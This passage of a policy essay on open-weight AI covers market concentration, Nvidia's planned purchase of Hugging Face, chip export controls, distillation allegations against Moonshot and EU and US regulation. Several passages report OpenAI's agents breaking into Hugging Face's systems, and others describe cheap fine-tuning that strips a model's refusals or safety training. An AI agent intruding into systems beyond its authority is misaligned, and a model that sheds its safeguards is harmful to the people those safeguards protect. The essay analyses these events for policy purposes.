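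Yet a company that fine-tunes K3 benefits from data it will never see, because the weights contain much of what the model learned from that data. Thousands of people may also have written examples and rated answers for a model, and whoever downloads it benefits from their work without paying them. The third premise is therefore too strong in the form Whittaker's argument needs. Publishing weights doesn't give others the means to make the next model, but it does share what the data, labour and computing power produced.

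Some of those means come from having users. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that programmers who use a hosted coding agent constantly correct it, explain what they want and show which answers they accept. The company that runs the agent can collect this feedback and train on it. When people run an open model on thousands of separate machines, that kind of feedback stays scattered, and the model's developer may never see it.

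Whittaker's fourth ingredient, distribution, includes existing customers, economies of scale and the power to set the standards that others build on. Open weights provide none of these, so they are most valuable to companies that already have customers but lack a model, such as the maker of Cursor, which built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Such use weakens the leading AI developers, but it mostly moves power from one group of companies to another.

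### How much hardware a model needs

Computing power is the hardest ingredient to do without, and the amount needed depends on the model. To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of the machines that run it. If each weight takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights need half as many bytes of memory as there are weights. A common type of data-centre accelerator, a chip built for this kind of calculation, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

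| Model | Memory for the weights alone | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 GB | None; it fits on a laptop |
| 30 billion weights at 4 bits, the size of Muse Glimmer | 15 GB | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 20 |

Kimi K3 is larger than the simple calculation predicts because its weights take more than 4 bits each on average. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* gives the format as MXFP4, in which each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot seems to have used this format mainly for the model's experts, the blocks of weights it switches between, and kept other parts at higher precision. About 50 billion weights at 16 bits each would account for the rest of the difference.

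For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion weights in all. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

The host also needs memory for conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight comparable chips from AMD. Each GB300 has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves roughly 0.7 terabytes for conversations after the weights are loaded. Eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200s hold at most 1.54 terabytes, not quite enough for the weights alone. A user's post on Hugging Face lists 16 of them.

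Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026), published shortly before the release, gives a much higher figure. It reports that Moonshot recommended 64 or more accelerators and concludes that a single machine with eight is not enough. Hyperstack rents out chips, so it benefits from a high number, but the two figures are for different workloads. Eight of the newest chips can run the model, while a business with many customers needs more, and vLLM's guide also recommends several machines for production traffic.

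An 8-billion-weight model is slow but usable on a laptop. The machine has to read all 4 gigabytes of weights for every token it produces, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Some devices can therefore run language models, although Whittaker says the models are not small enough for people's devices. Her point is a fair reason to keep one out of Signal, which has to work on cheap phones. Signal does use a much smaller open model to find and blur faces in photographs, and the pictures never leave the phone.

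The argument from computing power applies strongly to a model like K3 but only weakly to one that runs on a laptop. How far openness spreads power depends on how much people can do with small models.

### Chips, clouds and rival hosts

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) cites an industry estimate that Nvidia earns 80–90% of the world's revenue from AI accelerators. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained of Nvidia's "bizarre monopoly position" and said Europe had no alternative (Știrile ProTV, *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*). There are alternatives for running K3, since the model also works on AMD's chips and Huawei has announced support for its successor. But a European company that switches from Nvidia to AMD is just as dependent on American chips.

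Most organisations that can't buy the chips rent them from a cloud company. Nvidia has influence over this market too, because it guarantees some of its cloud partners' financing, which helps them buy more of its chips. Critics call this "circular financing", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge*. In November 2026, Nvidia told investors it would keep offering guarantees to strong customers who needed them.

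The usual reply to Whittaker is that published weights let hosts compete for customers. Lee and colleagues, who broadly side with Whittaker, agree that this competition exists and can lower prices.

Suppose a host spends $6 on chips and $1 on electricity to answer a batch of requests. A closed developer with no close rival might charge $20 for the batch. If the weights are public, competing hosts might push the price down to $8. The customer saves $12, and the developer loses its power over the price. The chipmaker still receives $6, and might be able to charge more, because lower prices lead to more requests and so more demand for chips. The July letter is right about prices and Whittaker is right about infrastructure, because public weights reduce the markup but not the payment for chips.

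The same weights don't always give customers the same service. K3 can take in about a million tokens at once, but Featherless limits it to 32,000, about 3% as much (*Kimi K3*, 2026). A customer who needs the model to read a long contract can't simply switch to Featherless.

Rival hosts may also find it hard to match the developer's costs. Coding tools often send the same long file with every request, and a host can save its processing of that file and reuse it. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* says Moonshot reports reusing saved work more than 90% of the time for coding. A new host that did so only half the time would process about five times as much new text for the same requests. Open tools can narrow this gap. The post on Hugging Face describes an openly published helper model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check. In one test, it raised the speed for each user from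 118 to 370 tokens a second.

### Download patterns and the hub

Downloads of open models have become less concentrated. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share has since fallen sharply as individuals, online communities and Chinese companies have published more models. This counts against the simple claim that openness changes nothing.

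A standard measure of concentration squares each producer's market share and adds up the results, so that a monopoly scores 1 and a market of ten equal firms scores 0.1. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten most downloaded developers had 53% of downloads, and the largest had 16.4%. That gives a score of about 0.05, which is below the 0.18 above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated.

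The largest "developer" on that list, however, is lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other organisations' models so that they run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek comes second with 9.6%. Crediting each download to the original developer, as Longpre and colleagues do in some analyses, would change the ranking. Someone who downloads a repackaged Qwen depends on Alibaba to train the model and on a volunteer or a small company to make it usable.

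These figures also cover only downloads from Hugging Face, so they describe competition between developers on one hub and can't show how much power the hub itself has. Hugging Face decides which models appear first in a search, which count as popular and which files to remove. But the weights are ordinary files that anyone may copy if the licence allows it, and Moonshot also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Hugging Face's power comes mainly from being the place where people already look for models, and if it treated them badly, they could switch hubs much more easily than they could switch chips.

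### The software on the laptop

To test whether running a model at home avoids all these companies, Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on people's own machines and underlies several popular apps. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on ordinary processors. Lee and colleagues sorted 7,681 changes accepted over three years by what they altered, and traced the employers of the people who wrote them.

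The program has widened access. It works with 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from companies with almost no share of the data-centre market. Of all downloads of its ready-made versions, 24.3% are for Nvidia chips, 8.7% for Apple, 6.3% for Huawei, 5.5% for AMD and 4.5% for Intel. Nvidia leads here too, but by much less than it does in data centres.

Independent contributors' share of the work has fallen, though, from about 65% of accepted changes in the first months to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over. Developers can publish a model's weights and leave others to write the code needed to run it. Across 69 model families, the companies that made the models wrote only 6.7% of the changes needed to run them, and the typical company wrote none.

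Hardware companies contribute much more, and Lee and colleagues think some of them use their contributions to gain an advantage. Their main example is Vulkan, a standard that lets one program use graphics chips from different manufacturers. Nvidia's engineers wrote almost none of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code before late 2024 and about half by 2026. One of these changes used a feature found only on Nvidia chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow.

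This is weaker evidence of "capture" than the study's title suggests. Making a program faster on Nvidia's chips doesn't make it slower on AMD's, and a count of changes doesn't show how important each one was. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the code for CUDA, their company's own system. The most active individual contributor to that code was a German university researcher working in a personal capacity. Llama.cpp also has a permissive licence, so anyone who dislikes its direction can copy the code and develop it separately.

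However, they would need people who understand it. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. The code is still free, but the program's built-in download option and its file-conversion script both assume that models come from Hugging Face's hub. A user who runs a model offline can still depend on Hugging Face to find the model, convert it and maintain the software.

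### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, so Nvidia is presumably paying more for the company's position than for its current business. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

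The sale reversed Hugging Face's earlier position. Lee and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report from January 2026 that the company had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor. Its earlier backers included Google, Amazon, Intel and AMD. These companies compete with one another, but they could all use the platform because none of them owned it.

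Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry is part of a wider investigation. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its other products. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and the department may take no action.

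If the deal goes through, one company will sell most of the world's AI chips, own the largest model hub and employ the people who maintain llama.cpp. Whittaker's argument would then apply at all three layers.

Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, that it would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a small site that tracks corporate promises, says only some of these commitments appear in Nvidia's official filing. The promise not to require Nvidia chips appears only in what Huang wrote himself, and he resigned as chief executive in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that his company would fight for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source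 AI?*

Buying Hugging Face could give Nvidia an advantage even if it keeps all its promises. People quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggested that it might arrange for models on the hub to run fastest on its own chips. Rival chipmakers use Hugging Face to test and tune models for their hardware, and they may not want to do that on a competitor's platform. Supporters of the deal reply that Nvidia's money could strengthen American open models against Chinese ones. Nvidia is unlikely to exclude rivals outright, since a hub is worth little without its users, but it could still set defaults that favour its own chips without most users noticing.

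### Shares of use and revenue

How much power open models take from closed developers depends partly on how widely they are used, and estimates of that differ greatly. OpenRouter put open models at 60% of the tokens used by Americans, while Mozilla estimated that they accounted for a third of the world's AI work and 4% of the money.

OpenRouter's data is probably a worse guide to the whole market than download counts. Longpre and colleagues considered using it but decided against it, because OpenRouter has a limited set of users and attracts requests for models that are hard to get elsewhere. People who want Claude, for example, can go straight to Anthropic. Download counts can also mislead, because a bank may download a model once and use it a million times, while some testing software repeatedly downloads the same old model without using it. To reduce this distortion, Longpre and colleagues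 counted only one download per person per day and, in much of their analysis, ignored models more than a year old.

Mozilla's two figures are consistent. If open models do a third of the work for 4% of the revenue, closed models earn about 12 times as much per unit of work. At the same price gap, open models would earn only about 11% of the revenue even if they did 60% of the work. A small share of revenue can therefore mean either that open models have failed to win customers or that they have made AI cheap.

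Revenue can also be a misleading measure of who benefits. When a hospital runs downloaded weights on its own machines, it may pay the model's developer nothing, but it still has to buy the machines. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Republic World's *'Going to Focus on Moving Forward'*. It earns money from both open and closed models because its chips run both.

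### Who pays for training and who gains

Artzi, the Cornell professor who compared safeguards to a locked cabinet, thinks commercial interests drive most of this debate. Free models could undermine the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. He says Hugging Face proposed a $100 million settlement after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and that the proposal looked to him like a gift to its own platform, perhaps meant to attract more users. He includes himself in the criticism, because academics like him need open models for their research. He deliberately says nothing about Google, which also employs him.

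Nvidia has a less obvious interest in open models. Its largest customers can afford to design their own chips, and Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI already do. Nvidia is better off if thousands of companies and governments run their own models, because few of them could do without Nvidia, and free models leave them more money for chips.

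That may explain why Nvidia is willing to pay for open models. It has committed $26 billion to them over five years, according to an analysis that Infobae cites. That is $5.2 billion a year, or about 1% of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia has also agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an American coding start-up. These sums are modest for Nvidia, but no university or volunteer group could match them.

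This cost is also why Artzi distrusts the comparison with open-source software, which relies mainly on contributed labour. If some open developers also train on the outputs of closed models, as Anthropic alleges, closed developers are covering part of the cost of open models without having agreed to it.

The other likely funder is the Chinese state. Artzi says "likely" because outsiders can't tell how much support Chinese laboratories receive or what the government asks for in return. But a government with a lot of money and a long-term plan could keep funding free models even if they never made a profit. In that case, he thinks the leading American start-ups should worry, because people's attachment to their apps would not justify their valuations.

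Anthropic would profit from restrictions on open models whether or not those models were dangerous, and Nvidia would profit from open release whether or not it was good for the public, so these interests don't show that anyone's arguments are wrong. They are more useful for predicting what happens next. If open models depend on a few sponsors, those sponsors can stop supporting them, as Meta partly did in October. When Huang resigned, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said it would be "very bad" for American open models, Infobae reports. Anyone can use existing models without a sponsor's permission, but the supply of new ones is not very decentralised when it depends so much on one executive.

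### Publicly funded computing

One response to the cost problem is for governments to pay. Tan and colleagues argue that weights are "inert" without machines to run them and people to maintain them, so open models need public infrastructure in the way that books need libraries. They want public money to cover a model's whole life, including data, training, fine-tuning and especially answering requests. Publicly accountable bodies, such as universities, national laboratories or non-profits, would host the models for people who can't afford the hardware.

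Some governments already provide computing power for open models. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer, and other open models have been trained on publicly funded machines in Germany, Italy and the United States. But public money can be spread too thin. In Europe, several countries used their grants to train models for their own languages, and no single project had enough computing power to compete with the best models. European projects now concentrate more on shared multilingual models.

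Public hosting would also require rationing computing time, because an hour that one researcher uses on a supercomputer is unavailable to anyone else. Published weights don't have this problem, since any number of people can copy them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares shared computing power to fisheries and irrigation systems, which communities have managed for centuries. The systems that lasted usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, how much they could take and what they had to contribute, and the users helped set those rules. A public AI service would have to decide whether a hospital should come before a start-up, and who makes that decision.

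Public computing would still leave people dependent on Nvidia if governments filled their data centres with its chips. It would also give the state more control over access, which might worry people in countries where the government is the main threat to their freedom. Openness helps with the second problem, because someone who loses access to a public service can still run the same weights on another host.

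Lee and colleagues make a cheaper proposal, which is to spend public money on the software that runs open models. Early investors gave llama.cpp enough money to start but no permanent funding for maintenance, and joining Hugging Face was the easiest solution. A grant for a few maintainers would cost far less than a supercomputer and could keep that work independent. It would do nothing about chips, but it might be the best value of these proposals.

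### Power and misuse are different problems

Some people worry about concentration, meaning who can make decisions for everybody else, and others worry about misuse, meaning what someone can do without anyone being able to stop them. A policy that helps with one problem can make the other worse, because being able to cut off a criminal usually means being able to cut off a critic or a competitor too. Anthropic used its control over its service to ban the group that ran an espionage campaign through Claude, and the US government used that same control to take Claude Fable 5 away from every customer.

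| Arrangement | Who can cut off an honest user? | Who can stop an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's service | The developer, or a government that orders it to | The developer |
| Large open model on rented chips | Each host or cloud, but the user can switch | Each host or cloud, but the attacker can switch |
| Small open model on a laptop | Nobody | Nobody outside the victim's defences |
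| Open model on a public service | The public operator, but the user can switch | The public operator, but the attacker can switch |

The two worries also seem to contradict each other. If weights are useless without expensive infrastructure, publishing them can't give everyone a dangerous ability. And if anyone can use them to cause harm, publishing them must spread at least some kind of power.

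The contradiction mostly disappears when one compares what competitors and attackers need. A company that wants to take customers from OpenAI has to run a large model for millions of people, then pay for a better one next year. An attacker may need only a few hours on rented chips. AISI tested two open models in July, and a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost less than $50 with either. Open weights can therefore help a small criminal group a lot while doing little to challenge the largest companies. That is a problem for people who defend open release mainly as a remedy for concentrated power.

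Concentration can create security risks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they reached a platform that millions of developers rely on for their models. If an intruder secretly altered a popular file there, the damage could spread to thousands of companies before anyone noticed. Several independent hubs would limit that damage, but each would have to be secure, and if one hub removed a harmful model, the uploader could post it on another.

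## Where rules can act: chips, interfaces, hosts, releases and deployers

A government can intervene at several points between the factory that makes a chip and the person who runs a model on it, and the rules at each point bind different people.

| Where the rule applies | Whom it binds | What it can prevent | How people get round it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmakers, exporters, cloud companies | A rival state training stronger models | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, making their own | Scarcer and dearer chips in restricted countries |
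| Interfaces | Closed developers and hosts of open models | Distillation, and misuse through accounts | False accounts, stolen keys, downloaded models | Identity checks, refusals, wrongly closed accounts |
| Hosts and hubs | Clouds, coding platforms, model hubs | Insecure models reaching ordinary businesses | Running the weights privately or using a foreign host | Loss of cheap models |
| Release | Developers within the government's reach | The spread of a dangerous new ability | Publishing from another country, leaks | Delay and the cost of tests |
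| Deployment | Hospitals, banks and other organisations | Errors, bias, agents with too much authority | Ignoring the rule | Staff time and slower adoption |

### Chip controls

Amodei supports rules at three of these points. In the July reply on Anthropic's website, he asks the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

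He supports chip controls because he thinks more computing power produces better models and China can make few advanced chips, so Chinese developers can't overtake American ones without American chips. The controls address his main worry, military superiority, whether or not anyone publishes weights. He also expects them to reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing developers that American law can't reach.

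Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors dismantled it. At roughly $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks, enough to train a model that EU law presumes to pose systemic risk. The largest training runs probably need many times more operations, so one such network could supply a serious laboratory but perhaps not the world's best.

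Stout calls the controls "expensive speed bumps". He cites a study of a 2007 American rule on exports to China. The study found that imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. The disagreement is partly about timing. A delay is very valuable if the next few years of AI decide who has lasting military superiority, but if progress is slower, China has time to replace American chips, and the controls may have helped create a competitor.

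Chip controls do little about weights that people have already downloaded. They are not designed to stop an attacker who needs only a few hours on rented chips.

### Distillation and the allegation against Moonshot

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, is cheaper than training it in the same skills from scratch because the stronger model already provides good answers.

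Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange returned 1,000 tokens, they collected 16 billion tokens, which would have cost about $240,000 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's early 2025 price of $15 per million. Large models usually train on trillions of tokens, so distillation on this scale improves a model that a laboratory has already trained at great expense. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it.

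On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable at industrial scale. According to Stout, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot used a platform designed to evade detection and accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that he also accused the company of obtaining advanced chips directly. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

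Neither account sets out the government's evidence. The closest public support is Anthropic's disclosure that Moonshot was one of the laboratories using fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and was describing its own records, and evidence that a laboratory collected Claude's answers doesn't show which model it trained on them. Claude's filters might explain why K3 is relatively weak at hacking, but Moonshot might also have put less effort into that skill.

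Even if the allegation is true, most of K3's abilities probably did not come from Fable. Anthropic launched Fable in June, withdrew it after about 72 hours and had it back in service by July. Unless Moonshot got access before the launch, it had only a few weeks to use Fable before unveiling K3 on 16 July. That may be long enough to collect answers for the last stages of training, but not to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch.

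People who accept the allegation still disagree about the remedy. Amodei thinks the main problem is that an authoritarian state backs the laboratories, so he wants penalties that deter them. Stout blames weak API security, and argues that restricting open models would protect closed developers from the results of that weakness and give them less reason to fix it. Just Security wants tighter chip controls as well as the sanctions Bessent mentioned.

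Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column, raises concerns for honest developers. It compares distillation to scientists studying earlier discoveries, and argues that the government should punish fraud, broken contracts and theft instead of the technique. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A broad rule against training on another model's outputs might restrict this practice, while a rule against false accounts would not.

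Congress has considered a narrower measure. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill against foreign adversaries who extract key technical features from closed American models. On 22 April, three months before Kratsios made his allegation, a House committee voted to send the bill to the full House.

Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Z.ai (Zhipu) is already on the list and still produced GLM-5.3, so listing a company doesn't necessarily stop it from building or publishing strong models.

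### Policing interfaces

Stout's proposal covers more than distillation. He wants governments to concentrate on access, laboratory security and physical infrastructure, and he describes the company that provides access to a model as the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent misuse most cheaply.

Stout also has legal reasons. He expects rules about services and transactions to survive in court more often than a ban on model files. An Entity List designation doesn't prevent an American from downloading a free file, and export regulations generally don't cover published software. The law that gives the president emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

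Checks on accounts also affect honest customers. Suppose a service has 24,000 fraudulent accounts and two million honest ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones. The company could ask for identification before closing a flagged account, but customers with good reasons to stay anonymous might still lose access.

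Interface rules would also need to cover the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service compromised its safety training at a cost of less than $0.20. Unlike someone who publishes weights, the developer can inspect the examples, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run it.

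A bipartisan House bill depends on the same kind of control. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and require them to build the means to do so. That could work for Claude or ChatGPT, but for K3 the government could at most stop companies within its reach from hosting the model.

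Stout has no way to control weights running on private machines, so he relies on good defences being just as widely available. He notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the systems from its AI security competition as open source. Sharing defences is a reasonable plan for software flaws, but it offers little protection against a biological weapon.

### Rules for hosts and hubs

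The Just Security article, whose author previously led AI diplomacy at the State Department, opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models. It proposes testing them publicly, using the results to write standards, and then restricting the models that fail.

The restrictions would fall mainly on companies that host models or build them into products. The Commerce Department already has a programme for foreign technology that threatens national security, and the article cites two precedents from it. In 2024 the department prohibited products from the Russian security firm Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it restricted connected vehicles from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule for AI could likewise name a single company, such as Moonshot, or cover a class of Chinese models.

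Such a rule protects people who use a model in good faith. The article cites research by the security firm CrowdStrike that found politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. (If the usual chance were 10%, it would rise to as much as 15%.) A company that gets R1 through an ordinary coding service may not know about this. The rule would not affect an attacker, who can download the weights. Start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models would have to pay more.

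Testing a model before restricting it would at least show whether the restriction is worth its drawbacks. The article says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

Model hubs can also check who downloads a model and remove dangerous copies. Tse and colleagues consider hubs and hosts the main point of control left once a model is published. But they report that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone alters it and uploads the new version, so a hub would have to track altered copies as well as originals.

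### Safeguards inside the hardware

Gomes wants to build safeguards into chips. He works for the government of Brazil's Federal District and is mainly concerned about countries that can't train their own advanced models. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. He argues that if governments restrict open weights without providing an alternative, people elsewhere will depend on foreign clouds or turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised copies.

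He supports this with a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade workplace bans, but weaker evidence of what happens when a government restricts weights, because typing into a forbidden website is much easier than running a large model.

One design he discusses, FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the data.

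Gomes proposes starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Chips would also report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of their functions if they failed to report.

The first rule would miss the attack Gomes uses to argue for hardware safeguards. He points out that removing a model's refusals takes negligible computing, so a record of large training runs wouldn't include it. To catch a job costing $500, the authority would have to record an enormous amount of ordinary work. The second rule would stop unregistered copies, but the most capable models would no longer be open in the usual sense, because strangers couldn't run them without permission.

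Older chips are another problem because they would stay in use for years without safeguards. Gomes accepts this and compares it to the gradual phasing out of leaded petrol. But an attacker may need only a few old chips, so the risk may not fall steadily as pollution did when old cars disappeared. Existing secure hardware can't make up for the missing safeguards on large models either, since most of it relies on ordinary processors, which are much slower. In tests with DeepSeek models, AI chips ran about 12 times faster on average.

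Hardware safeguards look more useful for checking agreements between countries. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a government couldn't easily hide one on old equipment. If the United States and China agreed to limit or test their largest models, signed records could help each confirm the other was complying. Nvidia and the few other companies that design and make these chips would have to cooperate, and governments would have to agree on who controls the rules.

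### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must prepare technical documentation for regulators, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but still needs the copyright policy and the training data summary.

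The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Tse and colleagues note that its developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights used per token and the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would exceed the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, which is not unusual for a large model.

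K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, as Moonshot's licence for K3 does for large hosting businesses. A model under the standard Apache licence, such as Muse Glimmer, is much more likely to qualify.

Gomes identifies a gap in the law on altering models. People who alter a model take on a developer's duties only if they change it significantly, and the Commission's suggested test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing the refusals from a frontier model takes a tiny fraction of that. Tse and colleagues describe the rule more broadly, as covering changes that significantly affect systemic risk, so a regulator might argue that removing refusals counts, though it would still have to find the person responsible.

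### American policy and tests before release

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and be ready to act, but not to restrict them at that time. Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, written by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, summarises this as finding that the marginal risks did not justify restrictions, but omits the advice to keep monitoring. The NTIA was also assessing 2024 models, which were far less capable than K3 or GLM-5.3.

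On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days of access before a developer gives a covered model to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days.

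On 4 August officials described the resulting framework to AI companies in a closed meeting. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the tests will not cover Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that American open-weight models are exempt too, though the government might review them later if their abilities improve sharply. The tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models.

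These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that officials had shown it to a few companies but not the public, according to UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

The mandatory tests Amodei proposes would go much further, covering hacking, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, including those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

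The American exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing a model before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw it afterwards, but the framework exempts those models from testing.

One partial defence is that officials don't need a developer's permission to test published weights, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer for a classified American test. Another is that closed models tend to reach dangerous abilities first, so testing them gives several months' warning of what open models may soon do. But testing weights after publication is too late to prevent their release, and a test of Claude doesn't show how easily someone could retrain K3. American developers of open models could also take part without China's agreement.

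Congress has moved towards promoting open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) records that the Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. The sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also publish assessments of foreign adversaries' models, covering censorship, data security and help with weapons, and compare those models with American ones. None of the measures in the announcement would ban a model or require a test before release. After the subcommittee vote, the bill still needed approval from the full committee, both chambers and the president.

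### Between publishing and withholding

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights immediately and withholding them forever. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model poses a broadly acceptable remaining risk even if someone removes its safeguards, so the developer can publish it with basic documentation and monitoring. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release. If a model crosses a red line, for example in biological or hacking ability, the developer suspends the release.

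To decide whether a model crosses the threshold, developers consider where people might deploy it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses when the first three outweigh the fourth, so the answer can change as defences improve, which is sensible. But the framework gives no common unit for comparing the four, so two developers could assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The developer also makes the final decision, and Z.ai, which helped write the framework, benefits from a standard that its own releases meet.

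Staged release, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, puts the reversible steps first. Vetted testers look for dangerous abilities, while the developer monitors an API to see how customers misuse the model. Each stage needs a condition that would stop the next one, because otherwise staging only delays the release.

The framework also suggests controlled downloads for approved users, which are riskier than the other intermediate options because any of those users could leak the file. Letting researchers study the model on the developer's machines would avoid that risk.

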